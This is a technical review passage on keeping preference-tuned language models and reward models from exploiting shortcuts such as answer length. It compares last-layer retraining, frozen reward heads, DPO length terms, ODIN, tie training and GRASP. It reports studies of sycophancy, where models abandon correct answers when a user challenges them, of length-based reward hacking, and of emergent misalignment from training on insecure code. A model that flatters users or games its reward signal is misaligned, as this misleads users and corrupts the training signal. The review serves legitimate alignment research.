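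In another test with artificial images, retraining the last layer could recover the intended feature unless the cue both predicted every training label and was much simpler than that feature. Length predicts preference labels far less reliably, so a preference-tuned model should learn other features too.

### Most of the gain comes from the balanced data

Kirichenko and colleagues also ran controls that separate freezing from balancing. All the figures below are worst-group accuracies.

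| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| New last layer, cue not balanced | 74.5% | 52.9% |
| Whole network, balanced data | 89.3% | 84.4% |
| New last layer, balanced data | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Refitting the last layer without balancing the cue made no difference on Waterbirds and gained six points on CelebA. Balancing the data without freezing anything produced 80% of the full method's gain on Waterbirds and 91% on CelebA. Freezing added less than four points on either dataset, and some of that may come from extra data, because the network in the third row started from general image pretraining and was never trained on the ordinary training set.

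Freezing the features is useful mainly because a small balanced set is then enough to retrain the model well. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 93.1% when the researchers reset only the last layer to random values and retrained it on balanced images. It fell to 90.7% when they reset and retrained the last block of layers on the same images, and to 35.6% when they did so with the whole network.

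Other researchers had reported that refitting the last layer helps even when the held-out set is as imbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this on the same four datasets in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They varied the balance of both sets and gave normal training the same total amount of data. Refitting brought significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. When the two sets were equally balanced, worst-group accuracy was about the same as with normal training, or lower.

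Hill and colleagues attribute the earlier successes to hidden balancing. One method, for example, weights each held-out example in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the original model's probability for the correct label. This gives more weight to examples the model gets wrong, which are often those where the cue points to the wrong label. In preference data, these would also include pairs that an annotator labelled carelessly, so the weighting could amplify labelling mistakes.

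### When one feature carries both signals

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions in the full collection had a coloured patch on the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. To build balanced validation and test sets, they digitally added patches to some malignant images.

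| Images | Normal training | After refitting the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The group that started lowest gained 21 points, but benign lesions without a patch then became the worst group, so worst-group accuracy rose by only 13 points. Patches still affected the refitted model, which was much more accurate on images that had one, whatever the diagnosis. If it simply took patches as a sign of a benign lesion, it would do worse on malignant lesions with patches than on those without. It may have learned to tell the pasted patches from the real ones, though Le and colleagues did not test this.

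The researchers looked for the cause in individual features. The new last layer gave zero weight to 96% of them, including some that responded only to patches. But some of the features it kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. A weighted sum can't separate these two responses. It can only cancel the response to the patch with another feature that responds to patches alone, and the penalty on the weights discourages using extra features. This evidence comes from heat maps of a few example images, and the researchers warn that such maps may be inaccurate.

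A reward model could have the same problem if one of its features rises both when an answer is more thorough and when it is merely longer.

### Balanced pairs can still have biased labels

In preference data, an annotator's preference may itself depend on a response's length. These image datasets mostly avoid this difficulty, since the background doesn't change whether a bird is a waterbird.

Suppose the longer answer is better in half of all pairs, and an answer's log-odds of winning rise by 2 if it is the better one and by 1 if it is the longer one. The longer answer then wins 95% of the pairs in which it is better and 27% of those in which it is worse, or 61% overall. A developer could balance the data by randomly discarding pairs that the longer answer won until it wins half of those that remain. This lowers the longer answer's log-odds by log(0.61/0.39) = 0.45, whether it is better or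 worse. A new head fitted to the remaining pairs will therefore still give length an advantage of 0.55, more than half the original bias.

The opposite error can also occur if annotators ignore length but longer answers tend to be better. Balancing the wins this way then teaches the head to penalize length. Both errors could have contributed to the mixed results Singhal and colleagues got from balancing. A held-out set for preference tuning needs balanced lengths and more trustworthy labels, such as labels for questions whose answers a program can check.

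### Frozen reward models on unfamiliar data

In a reward model, a developer can easily freeze the language model and train only the scoring head. One reason to do this is to save compute. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) points out that the language model already produces the necessary features while generating text. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) also updates only the head to save compute, and cites deep feature reweighting as evidence that this improves robustness. The controls above weaken the robustness argument unless the new preference pairs are better balanced than the old ones.

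*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compared frozen and adapter-trained reward models. Both were built on Gemma 2B, a small model from 2024, and trained on 8,000, 40,000 or 400,000 preference pairs. The frozen version had a small nonlinear head, and the adapters had rank 32. A third version, GRM, also used adapters but kept the original language-modelling head and trained it to keep predicting the winning answers. The reward head and the language-modelling head read the same internal features, so training the language-modelling head discourages changes that would damage the model's ability to write.

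The table gives accuracy on new pairs from the training source and on two unfamiliar sets. HHH-Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human judgments of chatbot answers.

| Training pairs | Method | Familiar pairs | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| 8,000 | Adapter | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |
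| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000 | Adapter | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 400,000 | Adapter | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

Freezing beat the plain adapter in only one case, on HHH-Alignment after training on 8,000 pairs. With 50 times as much data, the frozen model's accuracy on familiar pairs rose by less than two points, while the adapter's rose by six. The frozen features apparently lacked much of the information the head needed, or held it in a form the head couldn't use.

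The comparison may be somewhat unfair to freezing, because the paper gives a single learning rate, 10⁻⁵, for all these reward models, and a head trained alone may need a much higher one. The comparison also omits full fine-tuning and does not measure length bias. Always picking the longer answer can match up to 63% of preference labels, as it did on RLCD, so a frozen model with 64% accuracy could be relying heavily on length.

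GRM did best throughout, and in the two larger experiments its lead over the plain adapter was larger on unfamiliar pairs than on familiar ones. This suggests that training the features on a second task works better than freezing them. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) also improved a reward model by training its features on something other than preference labels. Wang, Gan and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B to write pairs of answers, without indicating which was better, and only then trained it to choose between them. On RewardBench, a common test of reward models, the resulting model scored 11.0 points higher than a standard reward model with a scoring head. They also changed the model's output format, so the extra training explains only part of the gain.

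There is less evidence for partial freezing. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) froze the lower layers of models with 150 and 400 million weights and trained the rest, using DoRA adapters in some runs. DoRA clearly beat full-rank training on reasoning pairs, but the experiments did not isolate the effect of the frozen layers.

### A frozen head can still learn length

The simplified DPO model of Moya and colleagues assumes that features stay fixed during training. This holds only approximately when DPO trains a language model, but it holds exactly for a reward model with frozen features and a trainable linear head, so their account of how a bias in the labels becomes a learned weight applies directly. A language model's features almost certainly contain information about length. If annotators reward length for its own sake, a head trained on their labels can use that information, however few weights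 it has.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, saw this happen in reward models for image captions. They trained linear heads on frozen Qwen3-VL models, which read both images and text. The smallest head had 2,048 weights. The winning caption in each pair was a real one from the web, so the experiment used the preference-tuning loss without human preferences.

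When the rejected captions came from other images, the head ranked 99% of its training pairs correctly but did worse on a benchmark than the untrained model. It scored only 22.4% on the part of the benchmark most sensitive to length. In another test, a model wrote the rejected captions for the same images, and these differed from the human captions in length and style as well as accuracy. The head trained on these pairs scored 36% on the benchmark, below chance. When it chose among a model's captions, it consistently picked ones that described more things not in the picture.

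Li and colleagues got better results by changing one fact in the real caption, such as the colour of a fence, to make the rejected caption. The two captions then had the same author and style, and usually the same length. But some other edits shortened the rejected caption, by about 5% in a third of all pairs, and the heads still learned a length bias. The bias was towards longer captions at one model size and towards shorter ones at another.

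Adjusting the training had much less effect than changing which layer the features came from. Across 540 combinations of learning rate, loss scale and weight penalty, every head ranked at least 99.5% of familiar pairs correctly. Using unfamiliar data to choose the best head changed benchmark accuracy by 0.03 percentage points, while taking the features from an intermediate layer instead of the last one raised it by 5.8 points.

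How much freezing reduced accuracy also depended on the pairs. With the edited captions, training only the last layer did as well as full fine-tuning. With 15,000 pairs from an existing preference dataset, unfreezing the model raised accuracy by 11 points, to 61.3%. The frozen features were good enough for spotting a changed fact but not for the broader judgments in ordinary preference data.

In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025), a penalty that sets many of the head's weights to zero improved the accuracy of a frozen Llama 3.2 1B reward model by at least 3%. But the penalty keeps whatever predicts the labels well, which can include response length. Removing length specifically requires extra information about it, as in the two-headed reward model ODIN.

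### Training only selected attention heads

A developer can also freeze most of a network and train only the parts that seem to cause a particular fault. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, did this for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. They used supervised training, not preference tuning, to reduce existing sycophancy, and did not test whether the method prevents a model from learning a shortcut.

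The researchers mainly studied Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model. When a user responded to its answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the model nearly always apologized. To find the cause, the researchers tested its attention heads, the separate units within each attention layer. They replaced each head's output with the output it produced when the user agreed instead, and measured how much less likely an apology became. About 4% of the heads had a noticeable effect. The researchers then trained only the most influential heads, using examples in which the model defends correct answers and corrects wrong ones.

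| Part trained | Correct answers kept after the challenge | Accuracy after the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Top 8 heads | 37.5% | 36.5% |
| Top 32 heads | 76.8% | 45.4% |
| Top 64 heads | 86.7% | 47.6% |
| 64 random heads | 74.1% | 45.9% |
| Rank-16 LoRA | 79.7% | – |
| All weights | 84.1% | – |

Before training, the model kept only 18.9% of its correct answers. Training 64 selected heads instead of 64 random ones raised this share by a further 13 points, but raised final accuracy by less than two. Going from 8 to 64 selected heads made a larger difference, adding 49 points to the share of correct answers kept and 11 to accuracy. Training the full model gave no further benefit, so which parts were trained mattered more than how many, but only once enough heads were trainable. This conclusion is uncertain because the selected heads trained for 240 steps and the full model for 120.

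Training fewer weights protected other skills. Accuracy on grade-school maths was 33.9% before tuning. It fell to 25.3% with full fine-tuning but rose to 35.5% when only the selected heads were trained. LoRA did slightly better, at 37.9%, and didn't require locating the fault first.

Neither approach removed sycophancy in general. In another test, where users stated an opinion before asking a question, the original model agreed with them 83.5% of the time. This fell only to 80.7% after full fine-tuning and 81.3% after training the selected heads. The heads that Chen and colleagues found may be specific to apologizing when challenged. To guard against a shortcut during preference tuning, a developer would instead have to freeze the heads that carry the cue, but the remaining heads could learn to carry it.

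## Restricting the shortcut instead of the whole update

Low-rank adapters, KL penalties and frozen layers restrict learning regardless of what the model is learning. A developer can instead restrict the model's use of one cue and leave the rest of the update free, but this requires information that the preference labels alone don't provide. Most of these methods target response length, which a program can measure exactly.

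### A length term in the DPO loss

Park and colleagues, whose DPO-tuned model wrote answers about twice as long as those in its training data, add a charge for length to the reinforcement learning objective:

maximize E[r(x, y) − α|y|] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and α is the charge per token. Solving for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO, gives the usual implicit reward plus α|y|. The loss becomes

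L = −E[log σ(m + α(|y⁺| − |y⁻|))]

where m is DPO's ordinary margin between winner and loser. When the winner is longer, the new term is positive, so the loss treats part of the annotators' choice as already explained by length and the pair has less influence on the model. A pair in which the shorter answer won has more influence. With α at 0.01, a difference of 100 tokens shifts the margin by 1.

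In the simplified DPO model of Moya and colleagues, this term changes only the learned weight on length, provided length is one of the model's features. The loss depends only on each feature's total weight in the margin. For length, that total is now β times the learned weight plus α, so the learned weight ends up exactly α/β lower than it would without the term. A penalty on all the weights is not guaranteed to leave the other weights unchanged.

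Park and colleagues tested the loss on Pythia 2.8B, a 2023 model, with dialogue data and Reddit summaries. They trained all the weights and used three values of β, so their experiment compares a length term with a KL limit but not with adapters. Runs with a low β and the length term produced answers about as long as those from ordinary runs with a β of 0.5, but their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, were nearly 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. The runs with the length term had also moved further from the reference model. Ordinary DPO needed a tight limit on all change to keep its answers short, and that limit apparently blocked useful changes too.

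The length term also changed the course of training. On dialogue, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Its win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept rising for the rest of the two passes. With the length term, answers hardly lengthened and the win rate kept improving. The final model won more often than the one trained with ordinary DPO, with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary training exploits length first and then fails to learn harder features.

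The length term did not remove the bias entirely. On answers from the dataset, the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length. On the tuned models' own answers, length still accounted for 30% to 46% of the variation in implicit reward, whatever the value of α. Some of this could come from the mechanical link between length and log ratios described earlier.

The length term also did not stop over-optimization. In later experiments on Reddit summaries, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that win rates still rose and then fell as the KL budget grew, and that the term might make the decline worse. Under small budgets, the regularized model won less often than the ordinary one, although it did better after a correction for length. GPT-4's bias toward long answers may explain part of that deficit, but it does not explain the decline at large budgets well. A model that can't exploit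 length can still exploit other errors in what it has learned from the labels.

The developer also has to choose α. The right value would cancel the undeserved part of the annotators' preference for each extra token, but the developer can't determine that part from the labels. SamPO, the down-sampling method described earlier, avoids this choice, but it corrects only the length bias that DPO's sum over tokens introduces.

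### Separating length inside the reward model

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, remove length from the reward model before reinforcement learning begins. Their reward model has two output heads that read the same internal features, one meant to score quality and the other length. Training applies the usual preference loss to the sum of the two scores, so together the heads have to explain the annotators' choices. A second loss separates them:

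|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

where r_Q and r_L are the two scores and ρ is their correlation with length across a batch of answers. Minimizing this pushes the quality score's correlation towards zero and the length score's towards 1. A third loss keeps the two heads' weight vectors at right angles. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality score.

The team trained every weight of the 2023 model Vicuna 7B on 22,065 comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset. The rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.422 to 0.008, and accuracy on new pairs fell by 0.9 percentage points.

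The improvement is smaller than that near-zero correlation suggests. On pairs where the longer answer was preferred, accuracy fell from 86.8% with the ordinary reward model to 82.4% with ODIN. On pairs where the shorter answer was preferred, it rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, so the gap narrowed only from 47.5 points to 37. The longer answer was preferred in 66% of the test pairs, which implies that the ordinary reward model picked the longer answer about 78% of the time and ODIN about 73%. Scores can be uncorrelated with length across many prompts and still tend to be higher for the longer of two answers to the same prompt, for example if answers to prompts that attract long answers tend to get low scores.

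Language models tuned against the quality score still did better than those tuned against an ordinary reward model. *ODIN* plots GPT-4's judgments of many runs against average answer length, so that methods can be compared at the same length. ODIN scored higher at lengths of 210 tokens and above; the untuned model's answers averaged 220 tokens. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred ODIN's to those from a model tuned against an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. Raising the KL penalty kept answers from growing too long, but it also kept the model close to its starting point and lowered its score.

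Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, point out that ODIN and length penalties assume a linear relation between length and reward. They first train an ordinary reward model without correcting its length bias. A small second network then learns to predict the reward from answer length alone, and the curve it fits can have any shape. They then train the reward model on the preference pairs again, with an added loss that penalizes correlation between its scores and the curve's predictions. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps so that the curve keeps up with the changing bias.

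The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes declined slightly. A linear correction would be too small for short answers and too large for long ones.

The table compares four reward models on new pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data. The last two columns describe language models that the team tuned with DPO on 8,000 pairs, after replacing the human labels with each reward model's choices. GPT-4 judged these models against the model before preference tuning, and the win rates are corrected for length.

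| Base model | Reward model | Accuracy, longer answer won | Accuracy, shorter answer won | Accuracy, all pairs | Answer length after DPO (tokens) | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% | 254 | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 227 | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 70.1% | 244 | 58.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% | 174 | 62.2% |
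| Gemma 2 9B | Ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% | 267 | 57.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Length penalty | 79.4% | 51.8% | 67.3% | 250 | 57.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 67.8% | 214 | 58.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Fitted curve | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% | 189 | 59.5% |

On Qwen, the fitted curve reduced the accuracy gap from 24 points to 8, while overall accuracy fell by less than half a point. On Gemma, it reduced the gap from 33 points to 3, and overall accuracy rose slightly. This is close to a matched comparison, since the reward models agree with the labels about equally often but rely on length to very different degrees. No general limit on capacity has been shown to separate accuracy from reliance on a shortcut this clearly in preference tuning. But the evidence comes from one dataset and one research group, which also ran the competing methods.

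### Pairs of equal quality

Moya and colleagues propose tie training, which changes the data instead of the loss. A developer adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in the cue, such as a concise answer and a padded version with the same content, and randomly labels one answer in each pair the winner. The developer then trains on the original and added pairs with ordinary DPO.

The random labels teach the model nothing about which answer is better, but they make it costly to have a strong opinion. If the model gives one answer in a tie a margin of m, the average loss over the two possible labels is

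−½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m)

which is lowest at m = 0. The answers differ only in the cue, so the model can reach zero only by giving the cue no weight. If the developer always labelled the shorter answer the winner, the model would instead learn a bias towards short answers.

In the simplified DPO model, ties add to Σ, the matrix of squared and paired feature differences, only in the entries for surface cues. They add nothing to μ, the average difference, because the random labels cancel out. Suppose ties make up a fraction t of the data. Let a be the average squared difference in the cue within ordinary pairs and b the same figure within ties. If the cues all vary equally and independently, then

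surface weight with ties / surface weight without ≤ (1 − t)a / ((1 − t)a + tb)

If 30% of the pairs are ties that differ in the cue as much as ordinary pairs do, the surface weight falls to at most 70% of its former value. If b is five times a, the weight falls to at most 32%. A few ties with a strong contrast can therefore reduce the surface weight more than many ties with a weak one.

In the earlier example, length and the intended feature each contributed 0.20 to a typical margin. The weight penalty, a general limit, reduced the intended feature's contribution to 0.04 and length's to 0.16. With 30% ties and b five times a, the intended feature's contribution stays at 0.20 and length's falls to about 0.06. This assumes that the two features are uncorrelated; otherwise, reducing the weight on length also changes the weight on the intended feature.

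The main test used the invented hotels described earlier. Moya and colleagues tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 5,000 ordinary pairs, in which the cues agreed with quality, and added about 2,100 ties, which made up 30% of the mixture. To make each tie, they took two hotels of nearly equal quality and randomly gave one the best possible value for every cue and the other the worst. They also tried weak ties, in which the cues followed the hotels' nearly equal quality and so barely differed.

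| Training data | Cues agree with quality | Cues uninformative | Cues reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With weak ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With ties, 10% of them strong | 90.8% | 84.1% | 81.7% |
| With strong ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Strong ties raised accuracy under reversed cues by 22.5 points and kept accuracy on familiar pairs at 92%. A model that ignored the cues should score about the same on all three tests, so the remaining differences suggest that this model still used them somewhat.

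Both the ordinary and the tie-trained models used rank-16 adapters and a β of 0.1, so those two general limits hadn't prevented the shortcut. The experiment included no full fine-tuning run, so it can't show whether the adapter weakened the shortcut.

In a separate set of runs with five repeats per setting, average accuracy under reversed cues rose from 64.1% with no ties to 86.4% when ties made up half the data. The first 10% of ties accounted for 11.4 points of the gain. The table's figure of 86.7% with 30% ties may come from a slightly lucky run, since the average reached 86.4% only when half the data were ties. In the small neural network, using ties for a quarter of the data reduced the accuracy gap from about 70 points to 45 and raised accuracy under reversed cues from about 25% to 70%.

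All these tests were synthetic, and the researchers had a formula for each hotel's quality, so they could construct ties without asking anyone. In real preference data, someone has to decide that two answers are equally good, and annotators who like long answers will not rate a padded answer as tied with a shorter one. The pairs don't have to be exactly equal, as long as the difference in quality is small compared with the difference in the cue. Moya and colleagues suggest rewriting answers to change their length, style or formatting while preserving the content, but they haven't tested this on natural preference data or established how unequal the pairs can be.

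### Adapters with separate parts

Two methods from 2026 keep low-rank adapters but control what the adapters learn. The experiments cover classification, image captioning and supervised fine-tuning, but not preference tuning.

Chung, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FiLoRA*, give each weight matrix several adapters instead of one. Each adapter belongs to a named type of evidence, such as the meaning of a text, visual appearance, sound or background. The layer computes with

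W + g₁B₁A₁ + g₂B₂A₂ + …

where each gate g is a number between 0 and 1. A small network sets the gates from a written instruction, such as one to focus on the plot and ignore the poster. The original model stays frozen.

To teach the adapters their roles, the team used two kinds of label. The model trained on the true label when instructed to use the intended features, and on a substitute label when instructed to use the surface cues. Another model had predicted the substitute labels from those cues alone. For film genres, it used the colours, lettering and layout of the posters. The developer therefore has to list the cues in advance and build labels that depend on them. The substitute labels agreed with the true labels 59% to 68% of the time.

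Chung and colleagues measured how strongly small changes to each gate affected the model's confidence in the correct label. With an instruction to focus on the intended features, the gates for those features had 2.6 times as much influence as the gates for surface cues. The ratio was 1.1 with a neutral instruction and 0.45 with an instruction to ignore the intended features. The named groups mattered, because in a separate comparison, assigning adapters to groups at random lowered the ratio to about 1.1.

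They then removed surface cues from the inputs. Ordinary LoRA and full fine-tuning both changed many of their predictions and lost accuracy quickly, even when only some of the cues were gone. FiLoRA changed fewer predictions and lost accuracy more slowly. The results are evidence against the idea that low rank alone protects a model, but they appear only as plots, and the models weren't matched for performance on the intended task. FiLoRA also had an advantage in training because its substitute labels gave it examples of relying on the cues.

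A cue can still have an effect despite the gates. The frozen model can respond to a poster's colours when the appearance adapter is off, and the plot adapters may have learned something about appearance. In preference tuning, substitute labels for length would be easy to make, because a program can mark the longer answer as the winner. The developer could then switch off the length adapter after training, much as ODIN discards its length head, but nobody appears to have tried this.

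### Removing a cue that nobody has named

The other adapter method doesn't require a list of cues. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, assume that an unwanted trait pushes the weights in the same direction on every example, while the intended task pushes them in many directions. The strongest single direction in the update should then belong to the trait. Their method, GRASP, has three steps:

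1. Train an ordinary low-rank adapter on the data.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find the strongest piece of each matrix's update, with output direction u and input direction v.
3. Discard the adapter and train a new one, removing the component along that piece from every gradient G:

G ← G − (uᵀGv) uvᵀ

The model keeps what it had already learned along this direction, but to a first approximation, training can't add to it. The method requires a second training run. In theory, if the task spreads evenly over k directions, the projection removes at most a fraction of the task's signal on the order of 1/√k.

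The first test involved emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. A 32-billion-parameter coding model trained to write insecure code gave misaligned answers to 59.1% of general questions, or 4.0% after excluding incoherent answers. With GRASP, both figures fell to zero. The model still wrote insecure code, as trained, 92.3% of the time, compared with 93.9% under ordinary training.

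In a test with natural text, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning. The model's probability of giving a right-leaning answer on other political topics rose from 0.336 to 0.473. With GRASP, it rose only to 0.397. Its financial answers scored 0.99 out of 5 for quality with GRASP and 0.77 without. The original model scored 1.69, so both kinds of training made the answers worse.

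Preference data fits the method's assumptions less well. Nearly every insecure-code example had the same malicious intent, but the longer answer wins only some preference pairs (55.7% in WebGPT). If every pair had equal influence, the pairs favouring brevity would cancel most of the effect of those favouring length, leaving only 11% of the effect there would be if the longer answer always won. Length might then not be the strongest direction in the update. The strongest could even be something the developer wants, such as refusing harmful requests. The method doesn't separate wanted directions from unwanted ones, so a developer would need to inspect the direction before removing it.

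Moya and colleagues suggest handling unknown cues in tie training by pairing answers across prompts, so that each pair differs in many surface features. They report no results for this.

### When a long answer is the right one

The correlation between reward and length is also partly legitimate. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often prefer detailed answers for good reason, and that some users ask for them. A proof or a travel plan may need several hundred tokens, while a question about a capital city needs one sentence. ODIN and the fitted curve both push the correlation towards zero, which removes the legitimate part along with the shortcut.

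The DPO length term has the same problem. At an α of 0.01, an answer that is 300 tokens longer loses 3 points of reward. The exact solution then makes it less likely relative to the shorter answer than it was in the reference model, unless annotators prefer it by more than about 20 to 1. That might be reasonable if the extra tokens are padding, but not if they supply a missing step in a proof. Zhao and colleagues mention another method, ALBM, that adjusts the reward for each prompt.

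Tie training can build this distinction into the data. A developer can label a concise answer and a padded one as a tie when the extra words add nothing, and keep ordinary preference labels on prompts that need detail, such as proofs. To benefit, the model has to learn when length matters. A model with a single weight for length can't do this, because ties on simple questions would reduce that weight for proofs too. A language model can learn the conditional rule, unless a tight limit on trainable capacity prevents it.

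A hedge such as "I'm not sure" improves an answer that is probably wrong and weakens one that is almost certainly right, so two answers that differ only in a hedge are often not a tie. To teach the model when to hedge, the developer needs labels that show whether the underlying answer was correct.
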